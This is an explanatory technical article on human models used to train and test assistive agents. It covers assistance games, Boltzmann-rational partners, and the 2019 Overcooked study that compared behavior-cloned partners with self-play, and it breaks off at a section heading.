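# Models of human partners for training and evaluating assistive agents

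## What a human model is and why an assistant needs one

An assistive agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that acts alongside a person and tries to bring about what that person wants. It may place blocks in a shared building, carry dishes in a simulated kitchen or answer questions in a conversation. Developers often train such agents by trial and error, which takes far more attempts than any person could sit through, so they use a human model, a policy that stands in for the person during training or testing. Researchers have built human models from recordings of human play, from the assumption that people pursue their goals almost optimally, from collections of artificial partners and from language models that write the user's messages. Assistants trained with idealized partners have often done badly with real people. Much of the research on human models is about why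 this happens and how much a more accurate model improves the assistant's help.

Reinforcement learning is a method of learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its situation, called the state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually weighted by a discount factor γ so that later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

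Many experiments with assistants use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO lets the current policy act for a while, then makes several rounds of adjustments so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely and those that turned out worse become less likely. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, in one update, because larger changes can ruin a working policy.

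Schulman and colleagues ran PPO for a million timesteps on each of seven simulated robot tasks, chosen because they needed little computation. A person who took one action a second would need about 278 hours to supply a million actions, and would have to start again whenever the developers changed a setting. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that simulated users also spare people the risks of dealing with a half-trained system.

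### The assistance game

The usual mathematical description of helping is the assistance game. Fern and colleagues (2014) studied a version with a hidden goal, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the two-player form. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal, θ, that only the person knows. Both players start out knowing the probability of each possible goal. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

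The shortest assistance game lasts one round. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person sees a parameter θ and acts, the assistant sees the action but not θ and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the two actions and θ. In longer versions, the players keep acting as the state changes.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the human policy as π_H(a | s, θ), the probability that the person takes action a in state s when the goal is θ. The assistant's policy is π_R(a | history), with R for "robot". It depends on the whole history of states and actions because the person's past behavior is the assistant's evidence about θ. Together the two policies have a joint return:

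J(π_H, π_R) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the shared rewards R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) at successive steps, and E is the average over goals and chance. The best response to a fixed human policy is the assistant policy that maximizes J.

An assistant's best response depends on how its partner behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person who makes two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely at the start, and the robot's human model is an expert who makes whatever would be worth most without the robot. If the robot sees the person make two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above one half and averages 0.75. Its best response is then to make 90 paperclips,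 which are worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the even split.

A person whose θ is 0.52 values two paperclips of their own and 90 from the robot at 47.8. If the person instead makes one item of each kind, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The person gains by departing from the robot's model, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect users to do so.

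Avoiding this difficulty by searching for the best pair of human and assistant policies is hard, because the number of pairs grows very quickly with the number of goals and actions. With ten goals and five actions for each player, even the one-round game has about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best pair's reward in the long run, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Achieving the best pair's reward would also require the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which an assistant's users have not done.

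### With the person fixed, a single-agent problem

Developers who train an assistant with a human model avoid the joint search by fixing π_H and looking for a best response to it. In the one-round game with ten goals and five actions per player, this leaves 3,125 assistant policies to compare.

Fixing π_H also changes what kind of problem the assistant faces. Suppose that the state is s and the assistant takes action a_R. The human model draws its own action a_H, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ with a probability T that depends on both actions. Summing over everything the human model might do gives

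P(s′ | s, a_R, θ) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).

The human is now part of the rules by which the environment changes, leaving a single agent that can see everything except the goal. This task is a partially observable Markov decision process, an equivalence that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train the assistant. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a policy learned from human play into their game simulator and trained an assistant there with PPO.

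Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved a different reduction, in which an imaginary coordinator chooses both policies at once. They kept the person as a decision-maker because only a decision-maker has a reason to teach. A fixed π_H includes teaching only if its designers put it there.

The human model enters the assistant's problem a second time, through what the assistant infers about the goal. After the person takes action a_H, the probability b(θ) that the assistant should give to each goal changes by Bayes' rule:

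new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

A neural network may never compute this formula explicitly, but the policy with the highest return has to act as if it did. The calculation doesn't compare π_H with a real person, so if π_H is wrong about what people do next or what their actions mean, the assistant learns the error as a fact about its world.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works through a case in which the consequences are severe. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person wants to build one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go either at the side or on top for shape B. The robot models the person as someone who builds as if alone and picks at random between equally good moves. Under this model, the person places the block at the side with probability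 1 if the goal is A and ½ if it is B. If the robot assigned probability b to A beforehand, seeing the person place a block at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b).

If the robot's belief in A starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, and the robot goes on to complete shape B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot rules out A. Whenever the starting belief in A is below one third, the person has no move that prevents the wrong structure. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because the person in this calculation is already perfectly rational.

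As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a human model that chooses moves by considering how the robot is likely to interpret them. Under this model, a side block identifies shape A, whatever the robot believed before. Earlier critics worried that a robot using such a model depends more heavily on its assumptions, particularly the assumption that the person means to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what the person does.

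People also change over time. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) concerns a person who chooses repeatedly among options while still learning which is best. In its simulations, an assistant with the correct model of the person improved results for most of the learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the person was already nearly optimal could leave them worse off than no assistance.

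The same reasoning applies to conversation. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the transition function of the assistant's environment, since the user's reply determines what situation the assistant faces next. A language model that plays a user tends to reply predictably, while people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. An assistant trained only with predictable simulated users has therefore encountered only a narrow range of the conversations it will have with people.

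### Why self-play worked in Go and fails with partners

The easiest human model to obtain is a copy of the assistant itself. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as the other players, so nobody has to collect human data. Carroll and colleagues list Go, Quake, Dota and StarCraft among the games in which agents trained with other artificial agents, often past versions of themselves, and did well against human experts. They did so even though they had not played with people during training.

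Carroll and colleagues answer that this mistake does not hurt the agent in competition. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. If self-play has found optimal play for both sides, the agent has already trained against an opponent that does as much damage as possible. A human who plays differently can only leave the agent's expected score unchanged or raise it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3, the opponent errs, and the agent receives 7.

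Helping is a common-payoff game, where both players receive the same reward. If the agent plays its part in the best pair of policies, a person who departs from theirs can only lower the joint return or leave it unchanged. The pair's self-play score is therefore the most the agent can expect with a human partner, whereas in a zero-sum game the self-play score of an optimal policy is the least it can expect against a human opponent.

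This example shows how much an assistant can lose by overestimating how often a person will cooperate. The assistant chooses between two plans. Plan L scores 8 if the person cooperates and 1 if not, while plan R scores 4 either way. If the person cooperates with probability p, plan L averages 8p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 7p, which exceeds 4 only when p is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. An assistant trained with a partner that always cooperates treats p as 1 and picks plan L, for an expected score of 8. With a person who cooperates 20 percent of the time, plan L averages 2.4, while plan R would have scored 4.

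An agent can fail even with a careful human partner, because two copies of an agent that train together can settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. No human partner would understand this immediately. Their own experiments in the cooking game Overcooked support the argument: agents trained through self-play did far worse with a stand-in for a human than with copies of themselves.

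Teams of people and self-play agents have nevertheless done well in Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain this, which is plausible but hard to check from match results alone.

### Training partners, test partners and fidelity

An assistant can practise with a human model during training, and developers can use a human model to test how well the finished assistant helps. A model kept only for testing is called a human proxy. Training and testing need separate models because an assistant adapts to the peculiarities of the model it trains with, so testing with the same model would overstate its skill. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings of human play in two and trained one model on each half. Testing with a separate model still won't reveal errors that both models share.

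Fidelity is how closely a human model matches real people, and researchers measure it in two ways. The first compares single actions using cross-entropy, the average of −log π_H(a | s, θ) over the actions people took. Lower is better, and a model scores low when it gave those actions high probability. The lowest possible value is usually above zero because people are not fully predictable. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution p to the model's distribution q. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all actions, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal.

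A model can score much better on this measure without improving the assistant's choice, as happens with the person who cooperates 20 percent of the time. A perfect model of that person has a cross-entropy of 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gives even odds scores 0.69, a KL divergence of 0.19. A model that is certain of cooperation gives zero probability to what the person usually does, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Even odds score far better than certainty, but an assistant that relies on them still picks plan L, because 0.5 is above 3/7, and still gets 2.4. A model that puts cooperation at 40 percent, twice the true rate, scores 0.59, but it leads the assistant to pick plan R and get 4.

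The second way is to let the model carry out the whole task and compare its results with those of people. A model can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Laidlaw and colleagues tested human models in a building task in the video game Minecraft. The model with the lowest cross-entropy was trained by behavior cloning (BC), which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded human action in each situation. Working alone, it completed 41 percent of the structure in ten minutes, while people completed 80 percent.

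Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small errors that accumulate. A model that errs on one action in a hundred, independently each time, has a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred actions without a mistake. One mistake can lead to a situation that appears in none of the recordings, where the model has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A test on recorded human actions cannot detect it, because every situation in the recordings resulted from people's actions, not the model's.

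## The 2019 Overcooked study: cloned partners against self-play

A clone of human play may be a better practice partner than a copy of the assistant, even though the clone accumulates errors. Carroll and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a cooking game. They trained some agents only with agents of the same kind and one with a clone of human players, then paired each agent with a second clone and with people. The agent trained with a clone did better than the others, by a wide margin with the second clone and by a smaller one with people.

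The game has since become a standard test of zero-shot coordination, working with a new partner without practising together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use it for this purpose. They still train their human proxies on the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released.

The 2019 study covers only part of the assistance game. Both players know the aim is to deliver soup, so the assistant has no hidden goal to infer. One of the researchers explained in a post, *human ai collaboration*, that it is hard to use deep reinforcement learning to learn both what a person wants and how to coordinate with them at the same time, so the team gave the agent the true reward and studied coordination alone. With a bad human model in this setting, the assistant may wrongly predict what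 its partner will do next, but it still knows what the partner wants.

### The game and its five kitchens

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for two players on a grid. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, so a score of 200 means they delivered ten soups. A test game lasts 400 timesteps. At every timestep, each player moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or "interacts" with the tile in front of them, for example by picking up an onion or putting it in a pot. Onions and dishes never run out. The current downloadable version, *Overcooked-AI*, also allows soups with fewer than three ingredients.

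In most of the five layouts, teamwork is difficult because the players get in each other's way or have to divide the work well. Cramped Room is a small shared kitchen where the players collide easily. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel between opposite corners of a circular path, and they block each other if they go in opposite directions.

In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup. In Forced Coordination, the players cannot collide, but neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it, but this strategy is easy to miss.

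An example from Asymmetric Advantages shows how a capable assistant can fail by assuming its partner is optimal. One soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the assistant delivers the soup, but the person is standing near the dishes and seems about to fetch one and deliver the soup themselves. The assistant predicts that the person will turn back for the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both players end up fetching dishes for the same soup, and nobody fills the second pot.

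### Cloning the players

Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them playing each layout for about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. In Cramped Room, the cutoff was 220 points, or 11 soups. This left 12 to 17 games per layout.

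The researchers randomly divided each layout's games into two groups, one for each clone. They split every game into two records, one per player, and each record paired the situations in the game with the actions that player took. Each layout provided about 36,000 of these paired examples, or 18,000 per clone. The researchers trained each clone on 85 percent of its examples and used the other 15 percent to check its predictions.

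The clone is a neural network that takes a description of the situation and returns a probability for each of the six actions. Carroll and colleagues had so little data that they described each situation with 64 hand-picked numbers instead of the whole grid. These include the positions, relative to the player, of the other player, the serving counter, the dispensers and the closest onion, dish and soup. They also include the position of a pot in each possible state, from empty to ready. A network with two layers of 64 units was enough for this summary. The agents trained by reinforcement learning received the complete grid, encoded in 20 layers.

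In early trials, the researchers also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to act so much like a person that a second network cannot tell the two apart. Behavior cloning produced better human models, so they used it throughout.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. A clone has no memory, so if a move changes nothing, the network receives the same input and gives the same probabilities. Carroll and colleagues added a hand-written rule that makes a clone take a random action after it has stayed in the same position for three timesteps. They saw no other important effect of the rule on the clones' behavior.

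The researchers trained five networks on each group of games, from different random starting points, and chose one from each group. One became BC, the clone used as a training partner, and the other became the human proxy. They picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than BC because a clone usually plays worse than the people it copies. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

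### Training an assistant with the clone

The assistant that practised with the clone is called PPO_BC, after its training method and its partner.

Training with the BC partner from the start usually produced a poor assistant. Both players receive the points for every soup, so an assistant that does almost nothing still earns reward when a competent clone delivers soups by itself. Carroll and colleagues found that training often settled on this behavior. An untrained assistant's first attempts to help may well obstruct the clone and lower the score, which would make it hard to improve through small adjustments.

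To solve this, the researchers began training with self-play, where the agent had no competent partner to do the work. They then steadily reduced the share of self-play until BC was the only partner. Forced Coordination did not need this step, because the pair scores nothing there unless both players contribute. The table shows how much human data each layout had and when the training partner changed.

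| Layout | Games kept | Minimum score to be kept | Change from self-play to BC, in millions of timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | 1 to 7 |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | 2 to 6 |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | BC from the start |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | 1 to 4 |

Carroll and colleagues compared PPO_BC with an agent that trained only in self-play and with agents from population-based training (PBT). PBT trains several agents together and regularly replaces the worst with a copy of the best, changing some of the copy's training settings, such as the learning rate. The population in this study had only three networks, all with the same design, and copying the best over the worst would tend to make them more alike. That may limit how well practice with them prepares an agent for a new partner.

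The researchers also tested BC as the assistant to see how well pure imitation would do. They then trained a PPO agent with the human proxy itself and called its score the "gold standard" because this agent was trained and tested with the same partner.

### Results with the human proxy

Self-play and PBT agents scored very well with partners like themselves. When Carroll and colleagues paired them with the proxy, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match the imitation agent. PPO_BC did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. The scores are averages over 100 games, with five training runs for each kind of agent.

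The gold standard was lower than the score of two self-play agents together, because the proxy is a weaker cook and limits what any pair that includes it can achieve. But self-play agents paired with the same proxy scored far below the gold standard, so the proxy's weakness cannot explain that gap. They scored lower because they had learned to work with a different kind of partner. The gap between PPO_BC and the gold standard shows how much the human model's inaccuracy lowered the score, since the two agents differed mainly in whether they had practised with BC or with the proxy.

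The imitation agent did surprisingly well, given that self-play agents are far more skilled at the task. Presumably its habits were compatible with the proxy's, since both were learned from recordings of people playing together. It still scored well below the gold standard, so it helped much less than a partner could have. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, questioned whether imitation was a suitable comparison, because an assistant should work with a person but need not act like one.

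These results probably overstate how well PPO_BC would do with people. BC and the proxy came from the same method, the same 64 features and the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that BC is "in all likelihood" closer to the proxy than to a real human.

### A planner that trusted its clone too much

The results for clones were less encouraging when Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with planners, which search through possible sequences of moves instead of learning a policy by trial and error. The search was practical in only two layouts, and even there they shortened the games to 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four.

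The study's "coupled" planner calculates the best joint plan for both players, makes its own first move, and then replans based on what the partner did. Paired with a copy of itself, it outscored the agents trained through self-play. Paired with the proxy, it scored far below the gold standard. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the plans required the partner to move as efficiently as possible and the proxy was much slower. Replanning after every move could not correct this, since each new plan still assumed an efficient partner.

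Another planner used a clone to predict the moves of its partner, the proxy. When the clone was the proxy itself, the planner did better than the coupled planner. When the clone was BC, the planner did much worse and often scored little or nothing.

This happened because Carroll and colleagues had made the search manageable by removing the randomness from the clones, so that each always took its most probable action. If two players without randomness return to an earlier situation, they repeat the same moves and end up there again. For example, the planner might wait for its partner to step aside because BC would do so, while the proxy also waits. Nothing has changed at the next timestep, so the planner makes the same wrong prediction and both keep waiting. These loops often lasted for the rest of the game.

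PPO_BC used the same human model without failing in this way. It had trained with a version of BC that sampled actions according to their probabilities, so it had probably learned to cope with a partner who did not always make the most likely move. The planner assumed the partner would always take the action BC rated most likely. The same clone can therefore be much more useful to one assistant than to another, depending on how much each relies on the clone's individual predictions.

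### Results with sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk to play with the self-play, PBT and PPO_BC agents. Each person played all five layouts with only one kind of agent. This between-subjects design prevents people from carrying habits from one agent to the next, but it leaves only about 20 people per agent, and differences in their skill add noise to the comparison.

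People scored higher with PPO_BC than with self-play or PBT in three layouts, and about as high as with the better of those two in the other two layouts. The researchers ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. They found an effect of agent type after accounting for the layout and for which of the two cooks the person controlled (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up tests, people scored higher with PPO_BC than with self-play (p = .01) or PBT (p < .01). In some cases, a person paired with PPO_BC also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

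Carroll and colleagues tentatively attribute the differences between layouts to how well BC imitated people and how well reinforcement learning worked. Both worked well in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, and there PPO_BC beat both the other agents and human pairs. In the other position, reinforcement learning was less successful and PPO_BC left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, BC was a very poor model of people, so the assistant had prepared for the wrong behavior. This pattern suggests that the accuracy of the human model limited how much the assistant helped, but the evidence is weak because there were only five layouts and two possible causes.

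The researchers also used the recordings of these games to measure how well each policy predicted what people did. BC and the proxy had much lower cross-entropy than the self-play and PBT agents. The self-play and PBT agents often gave almost no probability to the action a person took, which can make cross-entropy infinite, so Carroll and colleagues counted every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This capped the penalty for one action at about 6.9. It helped the self-play and PBT agents most, so the clones' real advantage in prediction was larger than in the published figures.

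### How firm the result is

Before the main analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games: 15 with PBT agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with PPO_BC. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person barely tried to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Participants knew their partner was an AI system, and the researchers suspect that these people were testing its limits.

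Sixty people each played five layouts, for a total of about 300 games, so the removed games were a substantial share. With the uncooperative games restored, the difference between PPO_BC and PBT remained significant (p < .01), but the difference between PPO_BC and self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The paper reports the overall test as F(2,250) = 4.10, p < .01, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about .018.

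Removing these games is reasonable for measuring how well an assistant works with someone who is trying to cook, but harder to justify for predicting how it would do with the public, since some users will test it or ignore the task. BC could not have prepared an assistant for these users, because the researchers had also discarded the lowest-scoring games from its training data.

The agents in the user study also differed slightly from those in the published simulations. Carroll and colleagues later found better training settings and used them to rerun the simulations, but they did not repeat the study with people. PPO_BC's smaller advantage with people could therefore be due partly to the older agents.

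Reviewers of Carroll and colleagues' paper raised two further problems. One noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts. Another asked whether people had played the layouts in a fixed order, which could have made them more practised in some than in others. The study did use a fixed order. All three groups had the same order, so this cannot by itself explain why PPO_BC did better overall, but it makes comparisons between layouts less reliable.

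The evidence that PPO_BC was a better partner than the PBT agents is therefore fairly strong for these kitchens. PPO_BC was probably also a better partner than the plain self-play agents, but this is less certain because the result depends partly on which games are counted.

### Rigid agents and people who adapt

The recorded games show that in Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. A self-play agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. PPO_BC learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

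In Coordination Ring, self-play and PBT agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the task. People had no fixed preference, so the two players often met head-on, and the agent kept pushing forward until the person gave way. PPO_BC could lead or follow. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect soup, even if someone was in the way, but tended to follow the direction the person had chosen when bringing onions to the pots.

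These habits are the kind of private convention that self-play produces. BC learned from people who went both ways, so PPO_BC would have met it head-on many times during training.

People, unlike the proxy, can also learn an agent's habits. In Cramped Room, the self-play and PBT agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was blocking it and another route was free. Some people noticed this and kept out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such adaptation made the difference between agents smaller with people than in simulation. It would have helped the self-play and PBT agents more than PPO_BC, because their habits required more adjustment.

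An average score over a whole game doesn't show how much the person had to adapt to the agent. If a person spends the first minute learning to avoid an agent that doesn't adjust, the pair may still finish with a good score, even though a good assistant would have done that adapting itself.

PPO_BC could not learn to make use of people's ability to adapt, because its training partner, BC, chose each action based only on the current state of the kitchen. Suppose a person who saw the assistant go clockwise several times in a row would then go clockwise for the rest of the game. Those early trips would have no lasting effect on BC, so training would never reward the assistant for establishing the convention, even though doing so might be the best policy with a real person.

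Carroll and colleagues propose giving the human model a memory or an explicit account of how people learn. They also suggest periodically recording people playing with the current version of the assistant and retraining the clone on those games. These recordings would show how people react to the assistant, which recordings of two people playing together cannot.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested several kinds of later agents with 40 people, who played one-minute games in the same five layouts. Teams with a person still generally scored lower than teams made up only of agents. The paper attributes this to differences in the participants' experience with Overcooked, which a single clone of the average player would not capture.

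### Human behavior or just more variety?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. BC acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an assistant that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations. Perhaps this variety made PPO_BC more robust, and it made no difference whether BC resembled people.

They think it unlikely that unfamiliar situations caused the failures. PBT is supposed to produce more robust agents than self-play, yet its agents failed in much the same way. The coupled planner also did badly with the proxy, even though no situation is unfamiliar to it, because it calculates a new plan from whatever situation it is in.

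The PBT argument is weak because three similar agents offer little variety. The planner results are better evidence that a wrong expectation about the partner is itself harmful. But the planner that relied on BC did even worse, so the results do not show that using a clone solves the problem. Only the planner with the proxy's exact policy improved, and no developer will have the exact policy of a real user.

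A commenter on *human ai collaboration* suggested that an assistant might not need to learn about people in advance if it could adapt quickly to any partner. A reply pointed out that preparing for more kinds of partners makes it harder to coordinate with any one of them. Two people who must both say "heads" or both say "tails" without talking beforehand can probably manage it, but someone who has to match an arbitrary agent has nothing to go on. If variety were the only aim, an assistant would have to prepare for many partners who don't behave like humans, and would lose some of the benefit of knowing what people usually do.

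Three years later, in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) cloned human play with neural networks that had to work across many Overcooked layouts, without the hand-picked features that had helped the 2019 clones. Assistants trained with these clones did worse with simulated humans than self-play agents did. The researchers then made better clones by taking a network that had already learned to cook through self-play and training it further on the human recordings. Assistants trained with these improved clones did better than all the others.

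Ordinary clones are also random and unpredictable, so they should have helped too if any varied partner were enough. Yang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning with a poor clone finds situations in which the clone's mistakes bring extra reward, often ones that two people playing together would never reach. The assistant then learns to exploit errors that no person makes. The test partners were simulated, though, so the experiment does not establish how much the improved clones would help an assistant play with people.

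Carroll and colleagues named one experiment that could count against their conclusion, which was to train an agent by self-play in many different kitchens. Such an agent could not depend on habits that suit only one kitchen, so it might learn the general ways of cooperating that people use. Researchers have since trained agents this way, and Zhang and colleagues report that the approach can produce effective partners for people without any human data. But some private conventions remained. In Coordination Ring, agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained separately across many layouts still disagreed about whether to go clockwise or counterclockwise.

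## Boltzmann-rational partners and people's consistent mistakes

A clone needs recordings of people doing the task, and Carroll and colleagues collected a separate set for every kitchen. Developers who know what a person wants can build a human model without recordings by assuming that the person usually picks good actions and sometimes slips. This assumption suits people whose slips are random much better than people who make the same mistake every time. Researchers have tried to allow for such consistent mistakes without collecting much more data.

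### One number for every kind of error

The most common version of the assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the return the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β ≥ 0 is the rationality parameter. Dividing each action's exponential by the sum over all actions gives that action's probability. The table shows these probabilities for a choice between three actions worth 10, 9 and 5.

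| β | Action worth 10 | Action worth 9 | Action worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that raising β from zero to infinity moves the model from completely random choice to choice that is always optimal. At values in between, the person makes an error less often the more reward it loses. With β = 1, the person takes the second-best action about a quarter of the time and the worst about once in 200 choices. The value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

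The Boltzmann-rational model builds on a 1959 proposal by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. In the example with β = 1, the odds of the best action against the second-best are 2.7 to 1 whether or not the third exists. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to whole sequences of actions. It modelled the routes that drivers take and used the model to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the theory to people who learn new information as they go and react to it.

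Entropy measures how random a choice is. Many distributions may fit a person's observed behavior, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them because it adds the fewest assumptions. Boltzmann rationality can also be justified in terms of effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a person who starts out indifferent between the actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. The Boltzmann policy is the best such a person can do, where β represents the energy available.

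One weakness is that the formula counts near-duplicates as separate options. Adding a second action worth 9 to the example lowers the probability of the best action from 0.73 to 0.57, although the person has no new reason to avoid it. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces objections about irrelevant alternatives to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, but adds that researchers have used the model widely, for example to explain how people bet and which advertisements they look at.

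### Training a Boltzmann partner with PPO

In a small grid world, a computer can calculate Q for every state and action. In larger tasks, developers can approximate a Boltzmann-rational person by training an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. The entropy of a policy in one state is the average of −log π(a). It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. For a single choice, the Boltzmann policy is exactly the one that maximizes

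average Q + (1/β) × entropy.

With the values in the example and β = 1, always taking the best action scores 10. Choosing completely at random scores 9.10, which is 8 for the average value of the actions plus 1.10 for entropy. The Boltzmann probabilities score 10.32, which is 9.71 plus 0.61, and no other mixture scores higher.

Over many steps, PPO only approximates the model. The exact calculation counts the entropy of later choices in the return, so it favors actions that keep many good options open, while PPO's usual entropy bonus rewards randomness only in the current state. Developers also often reduce the bonus during training. Yang and colleagues cut theirs from 0.2 to 0.0005 when they trained cooks by self-play across many kitchens, because they wanted the cooks to end up nearly optimal. A developer who wants a partner that makes mistakes has to keep the bonus larger until training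 ends.

### Why random errors cannot represent a habit

Suppose a person in the example takes the action worth 9 out of habit, 20 times in a row. With β = 1, the model gives each of these choices a probability of 0.27. It treats the choices as independent, so the probability of the whole run is 0.27²⁰, or about four in a trillion.

Choosing another β does not help much, because no positive β can make the second-best action more probable than the best. The value that fits this person best is 0.28, which raises the probability of the run to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. But at that value the model gives the best action a probability of 1/2 and the worst a probability of 1/8, although the person has never taken either.

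The model also cannot learn from the run, so its prediction for the twenty-first choice is the same as for the first. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the designers have specified that the person only wants to reach the office quickly, the model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

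This follows from the definition of the sequence version, which gives each trajectory, or complete sequence of states and actions, a probability proportional to exp(β × return). Laidlaw and Dragan show that one fixed policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, produces the same distribution. Earlier actions affect later ones only through the state they led to, so they carry no information about what kind of person is acting.

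*Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on simulated investors, divides human errors into random ones, which come from limited ability, and biases, which push decisions in the same direction each time. Boltzmann rationality models only the random errors. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest reasons why people repeat errors, including muscle memory, fixed biases and limits on how much people can calculate.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s), so that a person can be reliable in some situations and erratic in others. This may describe people better, but as long as β(s) is above zero, the best action in each state remains the most probable. The model therefore still fails to predict a consistent mistake, such as a person taking route A every morning when another route is better.

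An assistant that trains with a Boltzmann partner therefore gets no practice in learning its partner's habits. If the partner walks clockwise around Coordination Ring on one lap, that doesn't help the assistant predict which way it will go on the next.

### A distribution over whole policies

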